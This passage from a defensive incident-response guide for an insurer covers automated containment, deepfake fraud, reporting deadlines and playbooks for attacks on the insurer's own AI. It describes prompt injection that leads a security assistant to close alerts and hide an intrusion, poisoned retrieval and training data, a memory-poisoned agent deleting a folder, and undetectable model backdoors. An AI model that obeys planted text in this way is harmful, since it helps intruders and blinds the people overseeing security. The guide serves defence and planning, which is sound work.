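If *C* is $20,000 and *L* is $380,000 (both invented figures), the threshold is 20,000 / 400,000, or 5%. When an alert has an 8% chance of being real, a shutdown is justified because its expected cost is $18,400, compared with $30,400 for waiting. At a 3% chance, waiting has the lower expected cost.

Managers may find a 5% threshold hard to accept. If every alert were exactly at the threshold, 19 of every 20 shutdowns would be mistakes. Those 19 would cost $380,000 in total, and the one correct shutdown would save the same amount. The head of claims should see this calculation before approving the rule, or the insurer will probably abandon the rule after a few false alarms.

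The realistic alternative to an automatic shutdown is usually to wait for an analyst, so *L* is the damage the intruder would do during the wait, which is larger for a faster intruder. Suppose a person working by hand would cause an extra $20,000 of damage in half an hour, while an agent would cause $380,000. The threshold is then 50% for the person and 5% for the agent. At night, a shutdown might cost only $2,000 because no claims handlers are working, which lowers the threshold for an agent to about 0.5%. On a weekday, an analyst who responds within minutes might reduce an agent's *L* to $60,000, which raises the threshold to 25%.

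Attackers can exploit such a rule by triggering false alerts. Suppose 8 of every 100 alerts are real. Acting on all 100 saves 8 × $380,000 = $3.04 million and costs 92 × $20,000 = $1.84 million, a net benefit of $1.2 million. An attacker who adds 60 false alerts causes $1.2 million in wrongful shutdowns, cancelling the benefit. The share of real alerts falls to 8 in 160, exactly the 5% threshold. With one more false alert, the insurer would stop acting automatically under the rule, which would help a real intruder.

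Each mistake can also cost more when mistakes are repeated, because customers may forgive one interrupted afternoon but leave after a week of them. If *C* rises to $60,000, the threshold becomes 60,000 / 440,000, or about 14%.

Raising the threshold to allow for deliberate false alarms would also delay the response to real intrusions. Triggers that outsiders can't easily set off are a better choice. Anyone on the internet can cause 40 failed logins, but somebody who uses a decoy credential from a server's private files has already got inside. A smaller response also gives the attacker less to gain. Suppose suspending one account for 15 minutes costs $1,000 when it is a mistake and avoids $100,000 when it isn't. The threshold for suspending the account is then about a 1% chance that the intrusion is real, and an attacker would need 708 false alerts for every 100 ordinary ones to remove the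 benefit.

Limiting automatic actions, for example to three laptops an hour, prevents an attacker from shutting down the whole company by triggering them. However, an attacker could use up the limit with decoy activity before beginning the real intrusion, so when the software reaches the limit, it should urgently page an analyst and keep recording the alerts it would have acted on.

### Why defenders can't automate as freely as attackers

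The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* concludes that defenders can do a lot with AI but can't use it in the same way as attackers. It explains the difference with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are technical while "all defensive problems are political problems". An attacker mainly needs to know whether an exploit exists and how to avoid detection.

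In the insurer's case, defensive action is politically difficult because it interrupts other people's work. The security team doesn't own the claims system, and the head of claims must answer to customers if it stops. Attackers rarely need anyone's permission, and their mistakes do them little harm. An attacking agent that fails against 180 of 200 companies has still broken into 20, but if a defending agent gets 20 of 200 decisions wrong, any of those mistakes might stop claims payments or let an intruder continue.

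The NCSC's guidance on autonomous agents follows similar reasoning. According to the technology news site DIGIT, it recommends that an organisation first determine how much autonomy an agent needs, since some agents need only make suggestions. The insurer's first containment step may need no autonomy, because a fixed rule can suspend an account in a second and an attacker cannot stop it with a planted message.

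MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) goes further and rejects the idea of fighting AI with AI. It points out that fully automated attacks are not new. The WannaCry ransomware exploited a flaw in a common file-sharing protocol to spread from network to network without human direction, and it reached an estimated 3 million to 16 million computers. The example supports simple, fast defences, such as blocking connections between laptops. It is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because WannaCry relied on a single exploit to spread, while an AI agent can try another route when one fails. Investigating an attack is also a different task from containing it, and Hugging Face's experience suggests that a language model can shorten an investigation by days.

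### Suspected synthetic voices, videos and messages

Attackers may get in by persuading an employee to give them access. The FBI warns in its Countershift campaign that attackers pose as job applicants, employees and suppliers, increasingly with help from AI, to obtain real accounts through remote hiring and account recovery. During an intrusion, an attacker who sounds like the head of security could also phone the IT desk and ask it to restore a suspended account.

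The engineering company Arup lost about $25 million to a deepfake fraud in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK, about a confidential transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, but made 15 transfers after a video call with convincing fakes of the finance chief and other colleagues. The fraud came to light when the employee checked with head office.

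Organisations can't expect employees to spot fakes by looking and listening carefully. *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found an average accuracy of about 56%, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 49% to 62%, so the result is consistent with guessing. These experiments mostly used strangers' faces and voices, and people may do better with a close colleague, but generators have improved since then.

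Detection software is also less reliable on unfamiliar fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, by Chandra and colleagues (2025), tested detectors on material that circulated online in 2024. On a standard performance measure, open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but didn't match forensic specialists.

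Even a good detector would mostly flag honest callers. Suppose one in 1,000 calls about a payment is fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls. Only about 2% of its warnings would be correct. A procedure that works however convincing the fake is therefore protects the insurer better:

1. *Pause.* The employee ends the call or stops replying, and makes no payment or account change. Any employee may do this, and the insurer promises in writing never to punish someone for delaying a genuine request.
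2. *Call back.* The employee telephones the supposed sender on a number from the company's own list, never one from the message or call.
3. *Get a second approval.* Another authorised person makes an independent check before approving the request.
4. *Preserve the evidence.* The employee saves any voicemail, recording, message and meeting details, and sends them to the security team.

The second approver must not rely on the same call, because two employees who watched the Arup fakes together could both have been convinced. The list of phone numbers also needs protection, since an intruder who can edit the staff directory could replace the finance chief's number. A printed copy of the 30 most important numbers would avoid this. If the money has already gone, the employee should call the bank first, as it may still be able to stop or recall a recent transfer.

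The FBI gives similar advice for the insurer's own AI tools. A system that reads outside material such as emails or invoices should not be able to make payments or change records or settings until a person has validated the action. That person should follow the same call-back procedure.

### Reporting deadlines

The FBI wants to hear about suspected intrusions early. Otto (2026), in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*, reports that Leatherman asked victims to contact their local field office or file a report with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. An early report may help the next target, and victims don't need to prove that the attacker used AI.

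Regulators set deadlines. The main ones, as the laws and rules originally set them, are:

| Place | Law or rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Securities and Exchange Commission rule of 2023 | Listed companies | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material to investors |
| New York | Cybersecurity rule for financial companies | Insurers and other firms licensed by the state's financial regulator | 72 hours after determining that a reportable incident occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom |
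| EU | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations responsible for the personal data involved | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
| EU | Digital Operational Resilience Act | Insurers, banks and other financial firms | Four hours after classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| EU | NIS2 Directive | Many organisations in essential and important sectors | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 |
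| UK | UK GDPR | Organisations responsible for the personal data involved | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach, with the same exception for low risk |

The insurer's head of legal should confirm each entry before copying it into the playbook, because several of these rules have been under revision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. That month, the UK government introduced a bill with 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines for essential services and some of their suppliers. A 2022 US law requires critical infrastructure companies to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but the duty depends on a final rule from CISA. US states have their own breach laws with different deadlines.

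None of these deadlines depends on whether the attacker used AI. They run from different events, so the playbook should tell the team to record separately when it became aware of the incident, when it classified the incident as major, and when managers judged it material. Reports may be due while the team is still searching for the attacker's footholds. If an insurer covered by the EU rules learns of a breach at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, its first financial-sector report is due by 2 a.m. on Wednesday at the latest, and its data-protection report by 2 a.m. on Friday.

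The GDPR allows an organisation to supply information in stages, so the first report can separate what the team has confirmed from what it is still checking. SANS asks whether a company could prove that nobody tampered with its files, or could say only that it had found no evidence of tampering. The report needs careful wording because, in the first three days, an organisation can often honestly say only that it has found no evidence.

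Lowenstein expects regulators, insurers and courts to consider whether a company's decisions were reasonable given what it knew at the time. One member of the response team should therefore record each major decision as it happens, including the time, the evidence available and who made it. If software isolated a laptop at 2:04 a.m. because somebody had used a decoy credential, the record should include the rule it followed and which manager approved that rule.

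## Responding when the organisation's own AI is attacked

Rebuilding a server from a clean copy removes an intruder's changes. But an attacker can fool a model without changing anything, and a restored copy would make the same mistake. In *When the Playbook Breaks*, Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) imagine a company discovering that someone has been exploiting its AI assistant through prompt injection for three weeks. They observe that most security teams have mature playbooks for ransomware and stolen accounts, but very few have a written plan for this kind of attack.

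Investigators often repeat an attack to confirm how it worked, but this is unreliable with a language model, which can respond differently to the same text each time. Suppose an analyst at the insurer finds a suspicious username in the logs and gives it to a copy of the security assistant. If the username triggers the attack on 20% of attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and the analyst may wrongly dismiss the username as harmless. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore advise reconstructing events mainly from recorded interactions.

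There may also be no patch for a prompt injection. A vendor can reword the assistant's instructions, add a filter or move to a newer model, but each of these may change how the assistant handles unrelated alerts. The attack is also hard to investigate from network logs, where a request that tricks a chatbot into revealing another customer's data looks like any other successful request. The useful records are the prompt, the documents the model retrieved and the model's version, which many organisations don't keep.

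### Two response frameworks

The most detailed public guidance comes from the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) and OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025). Both extend NIST's response cycle to AI systems, recommend detailed logs and tell organisations to rehearse. They organise the work differently:

| | Coalition for Secure AI | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
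| Types of incident | Data, model, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction | Signs of compromise in the model, implementation, system and runtime layers |
| Severity | Priority based on impact | Scores from 1 to 4 for several kinds of impact, of which the highest counts |
| Containment | Varies with the system's design, such as whether it has memory or tools | Varies with whether the attack hit the system itself, its supply chain or an outside model provider |
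| Playbooks | Six samples in a format meant for software | Lists of steps for people |

The Coalition would class text planted in the insurer's login records as a deployment incident, while OWASP would class it as a runtime problem. The Coalition is inconsistent about evasion, in which an attacker alters inputs to fool a model. Its main list classes evasion as a model incident, but its executive summary uses a separate four-part scheme and calls it a performance failure. The insurer should use one scheme in every report, or it won't be able to count similar incidents.

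OWASP's layers are more useful in the first hour, because for each layer the guide lists signs of an attack on AI separately from signs of an ordinary intrusion. In the model layer, for example, a change in behaviour after retraining suggests poisoning, while missing model files suggest that somebody broke into the server.

Both frameworks also cover events without an attacker. OWASP, for example, includes an Air Canada chatbot that gave a passenger false information about fares. The insurer's security team can't handle every wrong answer from an AI tool, so it should take only cases with a plausible attacker or unauthorised access and pass the rest to the system's owner.

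As Meghnagi and colleagues explain, OWASP scores five kinds of impact: the AI's performance, data, availability, reputation and finances, and the effort needed for repair. The highest of the five becomes the incident's score. If the security assistant wrongly disables 40 accounts, the team might give availability a 3 and everything else a 1 or 2, so the incident is a 3. If the assistant also leaks customer records, data scores 4 and the incident becomes critical. Taking the highest score is better than averaging here, because an average could hide one serious effect among four minor ones.

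For a critical incident, OWASP gives example limits of 15 minutes to begin containment, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore service. It also suggests a response team of 8 to 15 people for a company with 200 to 2,000 employees. The insurer has six security staff, so it would have to add people such as the developer of the claims-fraud model, a lawyer and the head of claims.

### What to log

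The Coalition for Secure AI lists the fields an investigator needs for each interaction. They include the time, the user or program responsible, the full prompt, the full response, the model's name and version, the documents retrieved and every request to a tool. An identifier shared by all the steps of one task lets the investigator put them back in order. The Coalition also asks for the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and stresses keeping the raw response, since it may not be possible to generate it again.

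The insurer's assistant doesn't yet log which documents it retrieves. If it closed an alert because of a false statement in an old ticket, the team would need to know which tickets it had read and what they contained at the time.

*Quantifying AI Impact in Post-Compromise Incident Response* (Abid and Nanda, 2025) proposes measuring readiness by dividing the number of records an investigator can retrieve by the number needed to reconstruct the attack. If the insurer needs ten types of record and can retrieve seven, it scores 70%. The paper also proposes treating 80% or more as good and less than 60% as poor. Abid and Nanda tried the measure only in two simulated scenarios.

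The score also gives every record equal weight, so a team with nine of ten records would score 90% even if the missing one was the prompt. Abid and Nanda's minimum set doesn't mention retrieved documents, so the insurer should use the Coalition's list to decide what to keep and use the score only to track progress.

These logs will contain customers' personal data. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend treating them as a sensitive archive, with restricted access, a fixed retention period and masking where possible. The insurer keeps its assistant's logs for 90 days, which would cover a three-week attack but not a ticket that somebody altered five months ago. It could keep a much smaller record for longer, showing only who changed each lookup document and when.

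### Playbooks that software can run

The Coalition writes its sample playbooks in the style of CACAO, a standard for describing security procedures as structured data. A playbook has one start step followed by a series of actions, each with commands for software or instructions for a person. "If" and "switch" steps determine what happens next, "parallel" steps run several actions at once, and "while" steps repeat an action. The author can sign the playbook digitally so that software can reject a version that an intruder has edited.

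The sample for detecting poisoned training data runs a program to look for anomalies in a dataset, has a person review the results, and then ends, with no branch for what to do if the person finds poisoning. The other five samples do have branches, but they use a "decision" step and an "incident-response" playbook type, neither of which is in the Coalition's own lists of what CACAO allows. Software that follows the standard strictly may reject them, so the insurer should treat them as outlines and test any playbook before relying on it.

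Another weakness of the sample for prompt injection is that it begins by scanning for known malicious wording, which believable cover stories often lack. The insurer's version could start from an action instead, so that it works however the planted text is worded. If the assistant requests to disable an analyst's account, or more than five accounts in ten minutes, the software revokes the assistant's permissions, then simultaneously copies its logs and pages an analyst.

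### An evaded malware classifier

This playbook begins when a second product, an analyst or a program's behaviour shows that the endpoint classifier passed a harmful file.

1. Disconnect the laptop from the network, but leave it running.
2. Keep the file, its hash, the classifier's score, the threshold and the product version.
3. Switch on the second detector for new files on every machine, and block the file's hash.
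4. Search the past 90 days of email and endpoint records for similar files, and isolate any machine that ran one.
5. Send the file to the vendor, which starts the contract's deadline for a fix.
6. Test the fix on the original file and on newly altered versions of it.

The team should record the score quickly, because an update to the vendor's cloud service could change it within hours. It should consider the risks before uploading the file to a public scanning service, since attackers can watch such services for their own files, and an infected document may contain customer data.

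Step 3 catches more of these files, but not all of them. The second detector missed a quarter of them in the insurer's invented test, and blocking a file's hash stops only exact copies.

The search can produce more work than the team can handle. The email filter receives about 20,000 harmless attachments a day, or 1.8 million in 90 days. If the search wrongly matches 0.1% of them, the team has 1,800 false matches, which would take 150 hours to check at five minutes each. Requiring two similarities, such as the same unusual file structure and a sender the insurer had never dealt with before, might cut the rate to 0.01% and the work to 15 hours. But it would miss an attacker who used a familiar sender's hijacked account, so the team should automatically run attachments with only one similarity through an isolated environment if it can.

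The last step matters because the vendor may have blocked only the original file. If the tester makes the same type of alteration to ten other malicious files and eight still get through, the vendor has not fixed the weakness.

### Poisoned training or lookup data

The warning signs here are a model that behaves differently after retraining or an assistant that keeps giving the same wrong answer to one question.

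1. Stop retraining the model, and stop anyone from adding or editing lookup documents.
2. Copy the current model, its data and its logs.
3. Switch to the fallback, which for the fraud model means that employees review every claim.
4. Run the same test cases on earlier versions to find the last good one.
5. Trace the bad records to whoever supplied them, and check everything else from that source.
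6. Restore the last good version, or retrain on checked data, and close the route the attacker used.
7. Retest the model, then review the decisions it made while it was poisoned.

The team can find the last good version quickly by repeatedly testing a version in the middle of the remaining range and ruling out half of the possibilities. If the insurer has retrained its fraud model 12 times since a version it trusts, and the latest version is bad, four tests are enough, provided that every version after the poisoning shows the fault. The records added just before the first bad version are then the most likely cause.

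The team needs test cases that cover the kind of claim the attacker targeted. Suppose it has set aside 300 known false claims, 30 of them for windscreen repairs. The last good version caught 240 of the 300, including 24 of the windscreen claims. The poisoned version catches 225, but only 9 of the windscreen claims. The overall detection rate has fallen from 80% to 75%, which might pass as normal variation, while the rate for windscreen claims has fallen from 80% to 30%.

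A model restored from six months ago has not been trained on newer types of fraud. Retraining on checked data avoids this problem but takes longer. The insurer can restore the old version first and have employees review the claims it handles worst.

Deleting a poisoned lookup document may not be enough. An assistant usually searches an index of numerical representations made from the documents, and a deleted document can stay in that index. The Coalition's sample playbook for this type of poisoning therefore includes rebuilding the index after people have cleaned the records.

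### Tracing the poison to its source

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a tool for the tracing step. When a system that retrieves documents gives a wrong answer, RAGOrigin looks for the texts that caused it. It needs the question, the wrong answer and access to the documents, but not the model's internal values, so a company could use it with a closed model.

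RAGOrigin first narrows the search. It sorts the documents by their similarity to the question, gives them to the model in small groups and checks whether each group reproduces the wrong answer. It stops after enough groups have produced a different answer. It then scores each document in the narrowed set on how close it is to the question in the search index, how closely its meaning matches the question, and how strongly it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The document's responsibility score is the average of these three scores, and a clustering method separates high scores from low ones without a fixed threshold.

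In an invented example, the assistant wrongly states that failed logins from one address are an approved test. A genuine ticket about login tests scores 0.9, 0.8 and, for its influence on the answer, 0.1, which averages 0.6. A planted ticket has the same first two scores but an influence score of 1.0, which raises its average to 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, one with 16.7 million texts, and against 15 attacks, including three designed to defeat it. They report that it was highly accurate, with few false positives or misses, and that it outperformed eight other methods. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an earlier tool, RAGForensics, that also works from user reports of wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues found that this tool fails when an attacker disguises the connection between the planted text and the answer.

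These methods depend on somebody noticing a wrong answer and reporting it honestly. That is a serious limit for a security assistant, because people may never recheck an alert that it wrongly closes. An attacker could also file false reports to make the team delete genuine documents, so a person should read each suspect document before removing it.

Attacks on assistants that store their own notes are harder to investigate, since the harm may come long after the attacker plants the text. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an attacker disguises a command to delete a folder as a maintenance rule. The agent saves it as a user's preference, then retrieves it in a later session and deletes the folder. An investigator has to trace the deletion to the stored note and the note to the outside text, which requires logs of both sessions. *MemAudit* (2026) automates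 part of this by ranking stored memories by their likely role in the harm and removing those ranked highest. It substantially reduced the success of one such attack, but worked less well when a large share of the memories was poisoned.

If an attacker poisoned the data used to train the insurer's fraud model, the poisoned examples would be difficult to trace. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes two methods, Poison Forensics and GAS, that start from one misclassified input and look for the training examples responsible. Both performed less well when the training data was unbalanced, as the insurer's is, because false claims are a small minority of all claims.

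The team may have more success looking for a suspicious data supplier than for individual suspicious records. *UTrace* (2024) takes this approach for models that several organisations train together without sharing their data, and its tests cover ten poisoning attacks on image, text and malware data. The insurer holds all its own data, so it can simply group recent claims by repair shop, retrain the model without each group in turn and see which group's removal lets the model detect false windscreen claims again.

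### Checking that a repaired model is clean

No test can prove that a model is free of hidden behaviour. OWASP recommends checking a restored model's ordinary behaviour, attacking it again and comparing it with a trusted baseline. It also lists specialist tools for finding backdoors, such as STRIP, which alters an input in various ways and checks whether the model's answers change. If a backdoor is controlling the answers, they stay unusually constant. OWASP doesn't report how often these checks succeed.

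*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of querying will reveal. A fraudster who slips false claims into the insurer's data has much less control than someone who trains the model, but the result is a good reason to retrain from checked data when possible instead of trying to clean a suspect model.

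Tests can still show whether a particular repair worked. Suppose a planted username misled the security assistant in 8 of 40 replays before the repair and in none of 40 afterwards. If the attack's success rate were still 20%, 40 failed attacks in a row would occur only about once in 7,500 times, so the rate has clearly fallen. However, the result is compatible with a remaining success rate of up to about 7%, and it is little evidence of how the assistant would handle other wordings. The team should therefore add new cover stories to the test, along with ordinary alerts to check that the assistant still handles them correctly.

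### A hijacked security assistant

The assistant can keep doing harm while the team investigates, so this playbook starts by removing its permissions.

1. Revoke the assistant's access to tools in the identity service, and cancel its active sessions.
2. Have analysts handle all alerts themselves.
3. Copy the prompts, responses, retrieved documents, tool requests and stored memory.
4. List everything the assistant did since the earliest suspicious text, including every alert it closed.
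5. Check each action against the original records, and reverse the wrong ones.
6. Remove every copy of the planted text, including copies in the assistant's own tickets and notes.
7. Replay the attack on a repaired copy, then restore permissions one at a time.

Microsoft's *Create AI Incident Response Playbooks in Sentinel* recommends similar actions, such as revoking an agent's credentials and collecting its full history of prompts and responses. It advises organisations to write these playbooks before the AI system goes live.

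Revoking a permission can safely come first because it destroys no evidence, even though the Coalition advises making forensic copies before containment. Clearing the assistant's memory has to wait until step 3 is complete, because evidence would be lost.

Telling a hijacked assistant to stop is not enough, so the on-call analyst should be able to revoke its permissions without asking anyone. Revoking them by mistake creates a few hours of extra work for the analysts, whereas a hijacked assistant could lock employees out or hide an intrusion.

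Reviewing the assistant's actions takes most of the time. If it closes 120 alerts a day and the planted text first appeared nine days ago, the team has 1,080 closed alerts to check. At five minutes each, that is 90 hours, or 15 hours for each of the six analysts. They should begin with alerts about the same accounts and addresses as the planted text, then check those involving the customer database. Closed alerts are more urgent than disabled accounts because a wrongly closed alert may concern an intruder who is still inside, while employees who were locked out will probably have complained.

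Meghnagi and colleagues add that the team should work out what the hijacked assistant could have reached as well as what it did. If the logs are incomplete, the list of what it could have reached is the safer basis for deciding which credentials to replace and which customers to warn, and the insurer's attack graph already contains most of that list.

### What depends on the vendor

The Coalition for Secure AI assigns providers responsibility for the model's robustness, its built-in safeguards and the servers it runs on. Customers are responsible for the prompts and data they supply, filtering in their own applications and detecting incidents. The insurer's assistant involves two providers, the assistant's vendor and the company behind its language model, and each could plausibly refer the insurer to the other. The contract should therefore name one company that must respond during an incident.

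The insurer can carry out every step itself for the fraud model. For the other products, it can keep samples, change settings, revoke access and switch to a fallback, but only the vendor can retrain the model, restore an older version or explain what changed overnight. The insurer should ask in advance how quickly the vendor will hand over logs, whether it can return a customer to an earlier version, and how soon it will report a compromise of its own.

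If attackers compromise the model provider, OWASP advises replacing the access keys, limiting or suspending use of the service, and rechecking the outputs from the affected period with another provider or by other means. Before resuming normal use, the insurer should get a written statement from the vendor explaining what went wrong and what it fixed, and compare the new version's behaviour with the results of the insurer's own earlier tests. Without those results, the insurer would have to rely on the vendor's statement.

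### Sharing and reporting AI incidents

MITRE runs an AI incident sharing scheme for attacks on AI systems in real use. According to MITRE, anyone can submit an incident through a public website, and a group of trusted contributors receives protected and anonymised data. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) says a report covers the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker and how the incident was detected. Reports use STIX, a common format for exchanging threat data, so other companies' security software can read them.

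The insurer should remove customers' data from a report before submitting it. It should also delay publishing any planted text that still works against the product, and tell the vendor first.

In the US, CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, from January 2025, describes how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency, and provides checklists of what to include. It also explains what CISA may do with the information, such as coordinating a response or warning other organisations. Some of the legal protections for sharing come from a 2015 law that lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025, so the insurer's head of legal should check that the protections are in force before relying on them.

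The EU AI Act goes further and makes some reports compulsory. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as those that cause a death or serious damage to property, generally within 15 days of learning of them. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

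The amendment postpones the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, but the reporting duty is in Article 73, a different part of the Act. The duty therefore seems to have applied formally since August 2026, but to have little practical effect until December 2027, when the first of those rules starts to apply. The European Commission consulted on draft guidance for Article 73 in September 2025 but had not published a final version by late July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office will receive some of the reports.

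An insurer that sells in the EU should look mainly at its pricing models, because the AI Act's high-risk list includes pricing for life and health insurance. Its email filter and security assistant are unlikely to count as high-risk. If the assistant leaks customers' data, however, the 72-hour data-protection deadline for reporting a breach already applies, regardless of the AI Act.

### Tabletop exercises

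In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an incident talk through an invented one, deciding at each stage what they would do. CISA led two exercises on AI incidents in 2024 with other government agencies, companies and international partners. The first, in June, helped CISA write the collaboration playbook. The second, in September, simulated an incident in the financial sector and helped refine the draft. CISA did not measure whether the exercises made participants faster or improved their decisions.

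Evidence that rehearsal improves the response to AI incidents is weak, although the Coalition, OWASP, and Meghnagi and colleagues all recommend it. The nearest figure comes from IBM's 2023 study of ordinary breaches, which found that they cost organisations with a high level of response planning and testing $1.49 million less than those with a low level. Rehearsal may not have caused the whole difference, because companies that rehearse probably have better security in other ways too.

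The insurer can easily collect its own evidence. Abid and Nanda propose timing how long a team takes to cut off an attacker's access to AI tools after detecting misuse, and rate 10 minutes or less as good and more than 20 as poor. If the insurer takes 34 minutes to revoke its assistant's permissions in March and 9 minutes in June, it has improved at that task. It should change the scenario each time, because a team that repeats the same scenario may only be remembering the answers.

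The Coalition recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter. One of the insurer's exercises should combine an attack using AI with an attack on AI. In the scenario, the attacker's AI agent gets into a claims handler's laptop, plants text that leads the assistant to close the alerts, and starts moving towards the customer database. The organiser gives the analysts the assistant's reassuring summary first and the original logs only if they ask for them. The exercise tests whether anyone asks for the logs, how long they take to ask, and whether the team revokes the assistant's permissions while it is still containing the intruder.

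The team should also carry out the most important of these steps on a test copy, by revoking the assistant's access, restoring an old fraud model and searching 90 days of email. Talking through the steps won't reveal a broken script or a missing permission. If the search takes two days instead of the expected two hours, the insurer can fix that before it needs the results.
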